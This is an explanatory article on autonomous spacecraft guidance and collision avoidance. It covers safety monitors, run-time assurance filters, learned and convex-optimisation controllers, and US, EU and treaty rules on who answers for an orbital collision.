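A cargo ship approaching a space station has no such quiet period, so Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) carried a *safety monitor*, a separate, simpler system that watches the main controller and takes over if it is about to break a limit. The ATV weighed about 20 tonnes and made five trips to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015.

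Three main computers steered the ATV and compared their results, so that two could outvote one that had failed. Voting cannot catch an error in software that all three share, so the ATV also had a Monitoring and Safing Unit with its own computers and software. If the approach became dangerous, the unit could take over from the main computers and command a burn away from the station. The station's crew and ground controllers could also order the same burn.

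The monitor only had to recognise a few dangerous conditions and carry out one manoeuvre, so engineers could test it far more thoroughly than the main software, which had to handle a complete docking.

On the first flight, controllers tested the retreat manoeuvre well away from the station before allowing any approach. The ship then made two practice approaches, the second to within 11 metres, and backed away both times. It docked on 3 April 2008.

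### Checking each command before it takes effect

*Run-time assurance* extends the safety monitor to every command from any controller, including one whose workings nobody fully understands. When the controller proposes a command, a filter predicts where it would take the spacecraft and checks whether a safe escape would still exist from there. If so, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes a command from a simple backup controller, or the command closest to the original that keeps an escape open.

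Docking along a straight line is the easiest case. Suppose a capsule must touch the port at no more than 0.1 metres per second and can brake at up to 0.01 metres per second squared. If *d* is its distance from the port, *v* its closing speed, *v*₀ the permitted contact speed and *a* its strongest braking, then the distance it has to spare is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2 - v_0^2}{2a}$$

The capsule can still slow down in time as long as *h* is not negative. A *control barrier* keeps it that way by limiting how fast the spare distance may shrink:

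$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant γ sets how cautious the filter is. When plenty of distance is left, *h* may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to stop falling. Working this out for the capsule gives a limit on its acceleration *u* towards the port, where a negative value means braking:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table gives the limit for a capsule closing at 0.5 metres per second, with γ at 0.05 per second.

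| Distance to port (m) | Spare distance *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | +0.008 |
| 22 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | −0.002 |
| 15 | 3 | −0.007 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.010 |

If a learned controller commands the capsule to coast, the filter does nothing at 30 metres. At 20 metres it replaces the command with gentle braking, and at 12 metres it has to apply full braking. The filter needs no information about how the controller reached its decision.

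The guarantee depends on a correct position estimate and a correct model of the spacecraft. If the estimate puts the capsule 20 metres away when it is really 10, the capsule will hit the port at about 0.22 metres per second, more than twice the limit, even if it brakes fully from that moment. The result is the same if the distance is right but the thrusters give only half their normal push. A filter of this kind would not have stopped DART (2005), because its estimates were wrong.

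Designers can subtract a margin from *d* for the error they expect. With a margin of three metres, the capsule at 20 metres would have to brake at 0.005 metres per second squared instead of 0.002. A larger margin protects against larger errors but makes docking slower.

The approach is harder to use against debris because a satellite can't escape a collision by stopping, as a capsule near a station can. The filter would have to check that at least one acceptable burn still clears the debris, using tracking data that may be wrong.

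### Learning when to dodge

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that score better. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when a satellite should make an avoidance burn. A *Markov decision process* is a model of repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.

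The model has 21 steps of about eight hours each, matching how often new conjunction messages arrive. At each step, a small neural network receives the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its track, and whether the satellite has already moved. It then chooses whether to burn or wait. Fuel use makes up a quarter of the score, and the final collision risk makes up the rest. The network is compared with a conventional rule that always waits until 24 hours before the closest approach and then decides.

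Ferrara and colleagues had 161,124 real messages about 11,155 conjunctions from a set that ESA published in 2019. Only about 3% of those conjunctions were high-risk, so they also built a generator of artificial conjunctions with similar statistics.

| Test data | Policy | Total fuel (kg) | Average per dodge (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Learned | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Artificial | 24-hour rule | 1.1 | 4.7 |
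| Historical | Learned | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 | 4.7 |

The learned policy used less fuel per dodge because it moved earlier, but it also dodged more often. Dividing total fuel by average fuel per dodge gives about 320 dodges against 230 on the artificial data, and about 225 against 130 on the historical data. On the historical data, the extra dodges cancelled the fuel saving.

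The evidence on safety is mixed. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the learned policy protects against collisions at least as well as the 24-hour rule. But in one series of trials, which varied how much saving fuel counted, the policy moved the spacecraft less often than the rule did in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones. When saving fuel was the only goal, it never moved the spacecraft, which was the correct solution to the problem as posed.

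The simulation also leaves out air drag, treats the miss distance and its uncertainty as independent, and assumes that a dodge never creates a new conjunction. Even if the saving were still 2.5 grams per dodge in a better model, a satellite that dodges 46 times a year would save only 115 grams a year, which is small for the 300-kilogram satellite in the study. The policy did not control any real satellite.

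### Learning how to dodge

In a more ambitious study, *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026), a network controlled the thrusters of a simulated satellite in geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Once a second, the network received the satellite's position, velocity and remaining fuel, along with the positions of up to 100 pieces of debris, then chose the direction and strength of the thrust.

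They trained the network for a million steps, or about twelve days of simulated flight, and made the debris larger and collisions more likely as it improved. Their method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each round of training can change the network's behaviour. They then ran each of five controllers through 1,000 encounters.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Average delta-v (m/s) | Average fuel (kg) |
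|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, continuous thrust | 97.5% | 888 | 254 |
| Learned, seven fixed actions | 38.0% | 148 | 46 |
| Hand-written rules | 20.7% | 438 | 138 |
| Planner based on orbital mechanics | 27.5% | 12 | 4 |
| No action | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the manoeuvres were so large. A geostationary satellite needs to change its velocity by roughly 50 metres per second a year to hold its position, and the average dodge was equivalent to nearly 18 years of those corrections. It was also more than 350,000 times as large as the 2.5-millimetre-per-second burn that cleared the debris in the earlier example. The satellite ran out of fuel in five of the 975 runs without a collision.

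The scoring explains most of the wasted fuel. In an average run, the network earned about 640 times as many points for keeping its distance as it lost for using fuel. Luna and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and plan to correct it, though they consider the fuel use acceptable for the most urgent cases.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. When it took no action, the satellite collided after an average of 64 seconds. Real operators normally have days to act, and their methods would appear ineffective if they had to start a minute before impact. The first version of the rule-based controller avoided no collisions, and the researchers had to rewrite it to make it competitive.

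The network lost one satellite in 40 even though it had noise-free data on where everything was. Luna and colleagues leave noisy sensors, realistic thrusters and formal safety limits to future work. Their result shows that a network can learn to move out of the way in a simplified world, but it doesn't justify letting the network steer a real satellite.

### CORTEX: planning without learning

Software can also handle many constraints without learning how to steer. *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework for Close-Range Rendezvous* (Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues, 2026) describes CORTEX, a system for bringing a repair craft up to another satellite. It uses *convex optimisation*, which puts the problem into a form where any solution that is better than all those near it is also the best overall. The solver therefore can't stop at a second-best answer, and it finishes in a predictable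 time. CORTEX uses machine learning only in its camera software, which finds known points on the satellite.

CORTEX first plans a route with margins. It assumes 20% less thrust than the engine can produce, enlarges the forbidden sphere around the satellite by 20% and halves the angle of the final approach corridor. It also adds waiting times so the craft flies the critical stretches in sunlight. During the approach, it repeatedly solves a smaller problem to bring the craft back to its route. If the craft breaks one of the tightened limits, CORTEX plans a new route from there. If the craft breaks a real limit, it retreats to a safe orbit around the satellite.

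The researchers ran many random simulations with wrong starting positions, inaccurate thrust and missed burns. With the largest errors, the craft ended an average of 37 millimetres from its docking position, with a standard deviation of 44 millimetres, so some runs must have ended much further off.

They then tested the guidance on hardware, using a model craft that floats on a film of air above a three-by-two-metre granite table. In ten normal runs and eight with simulated engine or sensor failures, the docking error averaged 8 millimetres in position and 2.2 millimetres per second in velocity. Universe Today quotes Wijayatunga as saying that the craft retreated in some of the runs that went wrong, and recovered and carried on in others.

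Most such systems have had less testing than this. *A Survey on Convex Optimization for Guidance and Control of Vehicular Systems* (2023) found that researchers had tested guidance of this type almost entirely in simulation. But conditions on the table still differ greatly from those in orbit. The craft moved in only two dimensions, and a motion-capture system measured its position to within a millimetre, much more precisely than a camera in space could. The researchers tested the camera software on a separate rig.

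CORTEX's safety logic also has weaknesses. To keep the repeated calculation fast, its designers left out the forbidden sphere and relied on the margins in the original plan. The retreat starts after the craft has crossed a real limit, whereas a run-time filter would act while the craft could still escape. The craft must also stop relative to the satellite before it can replan or retreat, and it can't stop if its thrusters have permanently failed.

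### Learned controllers in orbit

A learned controller first turned a satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). The satellite was InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German craft orbiting at about 520 kilometres. Once a second, the controller, a neural network, received readings such as the pointing error and rotation rate, and set the torque of three reaction wheels. On its first attempt, it brought the satellite to within one degree of the target direction in 114 seconds.

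The controller could control only the wheels, so it could not change the satellite's orbit. A separate program, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the controller and would switch it off if a wheel turned too fast or the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. InnoCube would then drift until an operator reset it, which was safe because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles.

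The team gave the controller more authority in small steps. At first they ran it only during live radio contact, which lasted 12 minutes at most. Later they let it work unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. They also raised the speed limit on two wheels from 1,000 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, and on the third from 500 to 700.

The controller was trained entirely in simulation, where the satellite's mass distribution, sensor noise and orbit varied from run to run. The real wheels still had delays that the simulator had not included. They sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and near zero speed they could fail to respond to commands for several seconds. In one manoeuvre, such delays slowed the controller, which took 132 seconds to settle but never lost control. In a later series of seven turns, it settled in 44 to 96 seconds.

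This is good evidence that a controller trained in simulation can cope with some surprises on a real satellite. The evidence about accuracy is weaker because InnoCube measured its direction only by adding up gyroscope readings, with no star tracker to check them. Djebko and colleagues also flew the satellite's ordinary controller, a short formula, but they treat the comparison as background because nobody had tuned the formula for high performance.

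Learned software has controlled movement as well as pointing, but only indoors. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned controller to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves through the International Space Station by blowing air. On the same robot, researchers at Stanford University used a network only to supply a first guess at a route. A conventional optimiser then corrected the guess and enforced the limits. The guess cut the optimiser's work by about half. If the guess is bad, the robot loses time, but the optimiser still enforces the limits.

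### Language models at the controls

Researchers have tested language models as spacecraft operators only in simulation. In 2024 one team entered a model in a contest based on the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, where competitors' software had to chase or escape from other craft. The model had full authority over its simulated spacecraft. It received the situation as text, answered with thruster commands and came second. LLMSat, the design that requires mission control's permission for risky actions, also exists only in simulation.

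The contest used a model that is now far out of date, so it does not show what current ones could do. Second place measures average skill against other entries, but mission planners need to know how often the model gives a disastrous command, and that evidence is missing. A language model can also give different answers when the same situation is worded slightly differently, so there are many more cases to test.

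Planning is a more plausible job for such a model than firing thrusters. The model could turn a scientist's request into a proposed schedule, and ordinary software would check it against the limits on power, pointing and fuel before the spacecraft could act on it.

### What would justify more trust?

The strongest argument for learned control is that it moves the hard calculation to the ground, during training. Training can take weeks, but InnoCube's network then needed only 38 milliseconds per decision on a very modest processor. A network could in principle account for the forbidden sphere, the exhaust plume and the lighting at once, whereas CORTEX had to leave some constraints out of its fast calculation. But a network that satisfied a constraint in training may still violate it in flight.

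Speed matters less for avoiding tracked debris, since a satellite usually has hours to plan. It would matter more for avoiding fragments too small to be catalogued, if a satellite could detect them itself. In *An Efficient Neuromorphic Approach for Collision Avoidance Combining Stack-CNN with Event Cameras*, Coretti, Varile and Bertaina (2025) used a learned detector to find all nine moving objects in a two-minute recording of the night sky. They made the recording's faint objects visible but did not try to predict a collision or plan a burn.

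Changed conditions are a more serious problem for learned systems than for formulas. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. Varying the simulation widens the range of examples, but only in ways the engineers think of. A conventional filter can also fail outside its assumptions, as Hakuto-R's did at the crater rim, but ispace could trace that failure to one limit and correct it. Retraining a network to fix one case may change its behaviour in others.

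An operator could run a learned system in *shadow mode*, in which it proposes burns that the satellite does not carry out. Engineers would compare its choices with those of the existing software and investigate the differences. A fleet the size of Starlink would produce more than 200,000 comparisons in six months.

A record without collisions would be weak evidence that a learned policy is safe. If the risk before each of Starlink's avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2026 had been exactly at the limit that triggers a maneuver, a policy that ignored every warning would have had a 94% chance of causing no collisions in that period. Engineers would have to judge a learned policy by the collision risk that remained after each of its decisions, and by how it handled artificial emergencies much worse than any on record.

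## Who sets the rules, and who answers for a collision?

National governments set the binding rules for avoiding collisions in orbit. If a satellite damages one from another country, international law holds a government responsible, not the operator. No treaty settles which of two satellites must move, how early an operator must announce a burn, or whether software may decide to make one. Operators fill the gaps with private agreements and standards such as ISO's *Space systems* (2026), which covers identifying and avoiding collisions. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or a licence makes them compulsory.

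### What NASA requires of its own missions

NASA sets rules for its own spacecraft in NPR 8079.1, a directive that took effect in June 2023 and replaced an interim directive from 2020. It applies to every spacecraft the agency owns, develops or operates (NASA, 2023). It does not bind the public, and it binds contractors only to the extent their contracts require.

According to Newman's *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (2026), each mission must produce two documents. While the design can still change, the mission must complete a study of how the design affects the risk of collision, including whether others can track the spacecraft and whether it can move. Before launch, it must also have an agreement with NASA's collision analysts on daily procedures.

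In low orbit, a mission normally submits a new ephemeris every day and planned burns at least 24 hours ahead, and it uses NASA's usual threshold for deciding when to dodge. A spacecraft on its way to or from its working orbit gives way to active satellites already in place.

The directive also covers satellites that plan their own burns. The mission should have ground software that imitates the onboard system well enough to predict its burns, so that analysts can screen them. As in NASA's general advice, the mission should also be able to halt a planned burn and should report every burn the satellite starts by itself.

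These provisions are less binding than they appear. NASA reserves the word "shall" for mandatory actions, but it introduces this list as what the process "typically includes". A mission can also depart from the technical baseline if its agreement with the analysts allows it. That flexibility makes sense for an unusual spacecraft, but it leaves even NASA without a fixed rule on what an onboard computer may decide.

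### What an American licence requires

No single US agency authorises everything that private satellites do in orbit. According to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process*, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and an office in the Commerce Department licenses satellites that observe the Earth. The FCC licenses radio use and, in doing so, also reviews plans to limit debris. In March 2026 the Commerce Department proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of mission, such as satellite servicing. The FCC could then waive its debris rules for missions that hold one.

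SpaceX says it volunteered to report on the health of its constellation, and the FCC made those commitments part of the company's licence through orders in 2021 and 2022. In the half-yearly reports, the FCC asks for figures on conjunctions and manoeuvres, any difficulties in avoiding collisions, which satellites SpaceX has taken out of service, and whether it did so within five years of their starting work.

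In July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules with a new set called Part 100. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) requires operators, including foreign operators with permission to serve the American market, to share their ephemerides. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*, operators must also file periodic safety reports.

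The FCC encourages operators to update their ephemerides every eight hours but does not yet require it. It has asked for public comment on whether to require more frequent updates, whether the safety reports should list satellites that cannot manoeuvre as intended, and whether satellites must be able to avoid collisions until they re-enter the atmosphere. None of these questions is about who or what may decide on a burn.

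Under Part 100, applicants will mostly certify that they comply with the rules instead of describing how, and the FCC will presume that a compliant application is in the public interest. This should speed up licensing, but officials will have fewer chances to examine avoidance software before launch, so they will depend more on reports operators file afterwards.

### Warnings from Washington and Brussels

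The US government is also building a civilian service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to take over the routine collision warnings that the military now provides. President Trump ordered the change in 2018. In June 2026 TraCSS was still in a pilot phase, with 52 users and more than 11,125 satellites, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *“Pilot User” Map*. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* reports 62 users, a figure from a congressional hearing.

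The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* says that TraCSS will at first run alongside the military's service. The office expected a full release in 2026, but it will not publish a new schedule until it has dealt with known risks in the system. The administration asked for $11 million for the whole office in 2027, down from $52.5 million in 2026. According to FedScoop, the office's director told Congress that the work would continue, but he had not decided whether the government or a contractor would own the system, or whether users would pay.

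TraCSS provides warnings and data but does not order satellites to move. The Office of Space Commerce offers the data "as is" and says that nobody can sue the US government over it. An operator that loses a satellite because a warning was late or wrong therefore has to seek compensation elsewhere.

The European Commission proposed more direct duties in its draft EU Space Act of June 2025. Operators would have to subscribe to a collision warning service, and the act would also cover foreign companies that provide space services in the EU. As first drafted, the rules would apply from 2030, but the European Parliament and the member states can still change them. The duties would fall on the operator, whether a person or a computer plans the burn.

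### Two satellites that obey their own rules

Suppose satellite A belongs to an American company and dodges when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. Satellite B belongs to a company in another country and dodges only when the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. Their forecasts put B 530 metres behind A at their closest approach. With the same uncertainties and ten-metre combined radius as in the earlier examples, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 13,000.

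That is far above A's limit, so A's computer plans to move 530 metres forward. It submits the plan for screening and burns ten hours before the encounter. B does not need to dodge, but at the same moment its computer makes a routine burn that will carry it 1,060 metres forward. The computer has checked this burn against A's old forecast, and by that forecast B would end up a safe 530 metres ahead of A. B's operator does not announce the burn. Screening can take up to 16 hours, so neither satellite receives a new warning in time.

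| Burns made | Predicted miss (m) | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 530 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Only A's | 1,060 | 1 in 500 million |
| Only B's | 530 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Both | 0 | 1 in 400 |

Each satellite made a burn that its own rule allowed, but together the two burns put the satellites on a collision course. Suppose they hit each other.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, claims go to the *launching state*. This can be a state that launches a satellite, one that pays another to launch it, or one whose territory or launch site is used, so a satellite can have several launching states. If wreckage damages something on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state is strictly liable, which means the victim does not have to prove fault. If one satellite damages another in space, the launching state pays only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of people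 for whom it is responsible.

The best-known claim was for damage on the ground, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada eventually accepted three million Canadian dollars. The 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 could have tested the fault rule, but no public claim followed. Any claim would have been awkward because a Russian rocket had also launched Iridium 33.

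The company that owns A cannot bring its own claim under the Convention. Its government has to do so, first through diplomacy and then, if that brings no settlement within a year, before a three-person commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. If the two satellites had the same launching state, the Convention would not cover that state's own companies, and they would have to rely on national courts.

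### What would count as fault?

The Convention does not define fault or mention software. Because it refers to the fault of states and persons, a commission would have to examine the conduct of the people who chose the limits for the two computers, tested them and supervised them.

B's threshold is unlikely to count as fault, since NASA and most operators use the same one. A's stricter limit doesn't look careless either. The satellites would probably have missed each other if A had stayed where it was, but A's operator had no way to know that.

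The use of stale data is harder to judge. Both computers relied on outdated forecasts, but an operator with no reason to doubt the latest published forecast can reasonably use it. A's operator would be in a weaker position if B had often made unannounced burns before, or if A's staff had fresher tracking data and failed to upload them.

B's failure to announce its burn is the strongest ground for a claim. If B's operator served American customers, its silence might breach the FCC's new duty to share ephemerides, although an operator that updated its forecast every eight hours could still leave a burn undisclosed for most of that time. If B's country had no such rule, A's government would have to argue that any careful operator announces its burns, citing standards and NASA's published advice. B's government could fairly point out that A submitted its plan less than 24 hours ahead, which is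 later than NASA normally expects of its own missions and too late to guarantee that the screening would catch it.

A failure to pause matters only if someone knew of the danger in time. Suppose A's staff had called B's two hours before the burns and asked them to keep B on its published path. If B's staff ignored the call, they would clearly be at fault. If they agreed but had no command to stop the software, the fault would be the earlier decision to fly without one. NASA expects its missions to have that command, but its directive does not apply to B's operator.

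On these facts B's operator seems more to blame, though not entirely. Under the Convention, two states that jointly damage a third share the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. The Convention has no such formula for damage they do to each other. Any division would also depend on the two companies' logs of what data each computer had and when.

There would be even less evidence around the Moon or Mars. Newman notes that neither has a radar catalogue, so NASA's screening depends on missions' own forecasts and reported uncertainties.

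### Disclosure, right of way, or neither?

SpaceX wants every operator, including foreign ones that serve American customers, to publish the same information it does. It argues that small constellations can also create a high risk, and that one-sided reporting misleads the public about which systems are dangerous. SpaceX has an obvious interest in this, because its manoeuvres attract press coverage while most of its rivals report nothing. But the argument is sound, because nobody can compare avoidance systems using one company's figures. SpaceX also wants regulators to check the quality of the ephemerides operators share, which would matter more in practice than counting burns.

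Even if A and B had both published their plans ten hours ahead, the screening could still have finished too late to save them. A right-of-way rule would address this by setting in advance which satellite moves. Under NASA's rule, a spacecraft in transit gives way, but that does not help when both satellites are in their working orbits. Another rule could have the satellite with the stricter limit always move, much as Starlink satellites move for NASA's. A would then have dodged, but B's routine burn would still have spoiled the dodge.

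At sea, when one vessel must keep out of the way, the other must hold its course and speed. A right-of-way rule in orbit would similarly need to require the satellite with priority to stay on its published path.

Fixed rules also have critics. In comments to the FCC, the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, recommended basing reporting duties on what a spacecraft does, with more frequent updates from servicing craft that manoeuvre often. CONFERS, a trade group for satellite servicing, wanted a way to share ephemerides without revealing the position of secret government customers. A satellite that can change course only through air drag may be unable to give way in time, even if a rule requires it to. Newman and Hejduk rejected a central authority for Starling partly because operators had already negotiated so many exceptions.

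A universal rule requiring 24 hours' notice would have given B's operator time to see A's plan. But Starlink satellites usually burn within about five hours after the plan is final, so Starlink would have to commit to burns a day ahead, before later tracking showed that many were unnecessary. A shorter notice period would suit Starlink but not an operator whose staff plan burns by hand. Faster screening would ease this conflict more than a compromise on the notice period.

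There is a stronger case for a few common duties than for one complete code. Any operator can announce its burns and keep to them, whatever engine its satellite has. The hypothetical collision would not have happened if B's operator had done so early enough. Thresholds can differ without much harm as long as each operator knows what the other will do.

### Operators outside the system

American licence rules apply to a foreign operator only if it wants American customers. SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details, although they control a significant portion of the satellites that can manoeuvre. When SpaceX cannot find a contact for a dangerous conjunction, it tries other ways to reach the operator, and if those fail, it moves its own satellite.

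In the disputes described earlier, by contrast, China's foreign ministry said that the Americans had not answered its emails, and Cao of Emposat wanted governments to settle the rules for sharing data. Both were responding to particular incidents, and neither addressed SpaceX's general complaint that ephemerides are missing.

SpaceX's figures suggest that missing contacts explain only part of its collision-avoidance workload. Of the ten satellites that Starlink dodged most often in the six months to May 2026, five were Chinese and five belonged to two Western companies, Satellogic and Aerospacelab. The Western companies' satellites accounted for nearly half of the manoeuvres that the ten caused.

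In any country, a launch can leave a gap in collision screening, because compulsory screening of the launch ends before the military has catalogued the new satellites and begun to screen them. SpaceX says this gap can last from a day to several weeks. It releases its own satellites into a sparsely used orbit at about 300 kilometres, arranges temporary catalogue numbers beforehand and uploads their ephemerides within hours. It has suggested that the FCC require all operators to submit ephemerides within eight hours of deployment. NASA wants applicants to estimate the length of the gap before launch and report its actual length afterwards.
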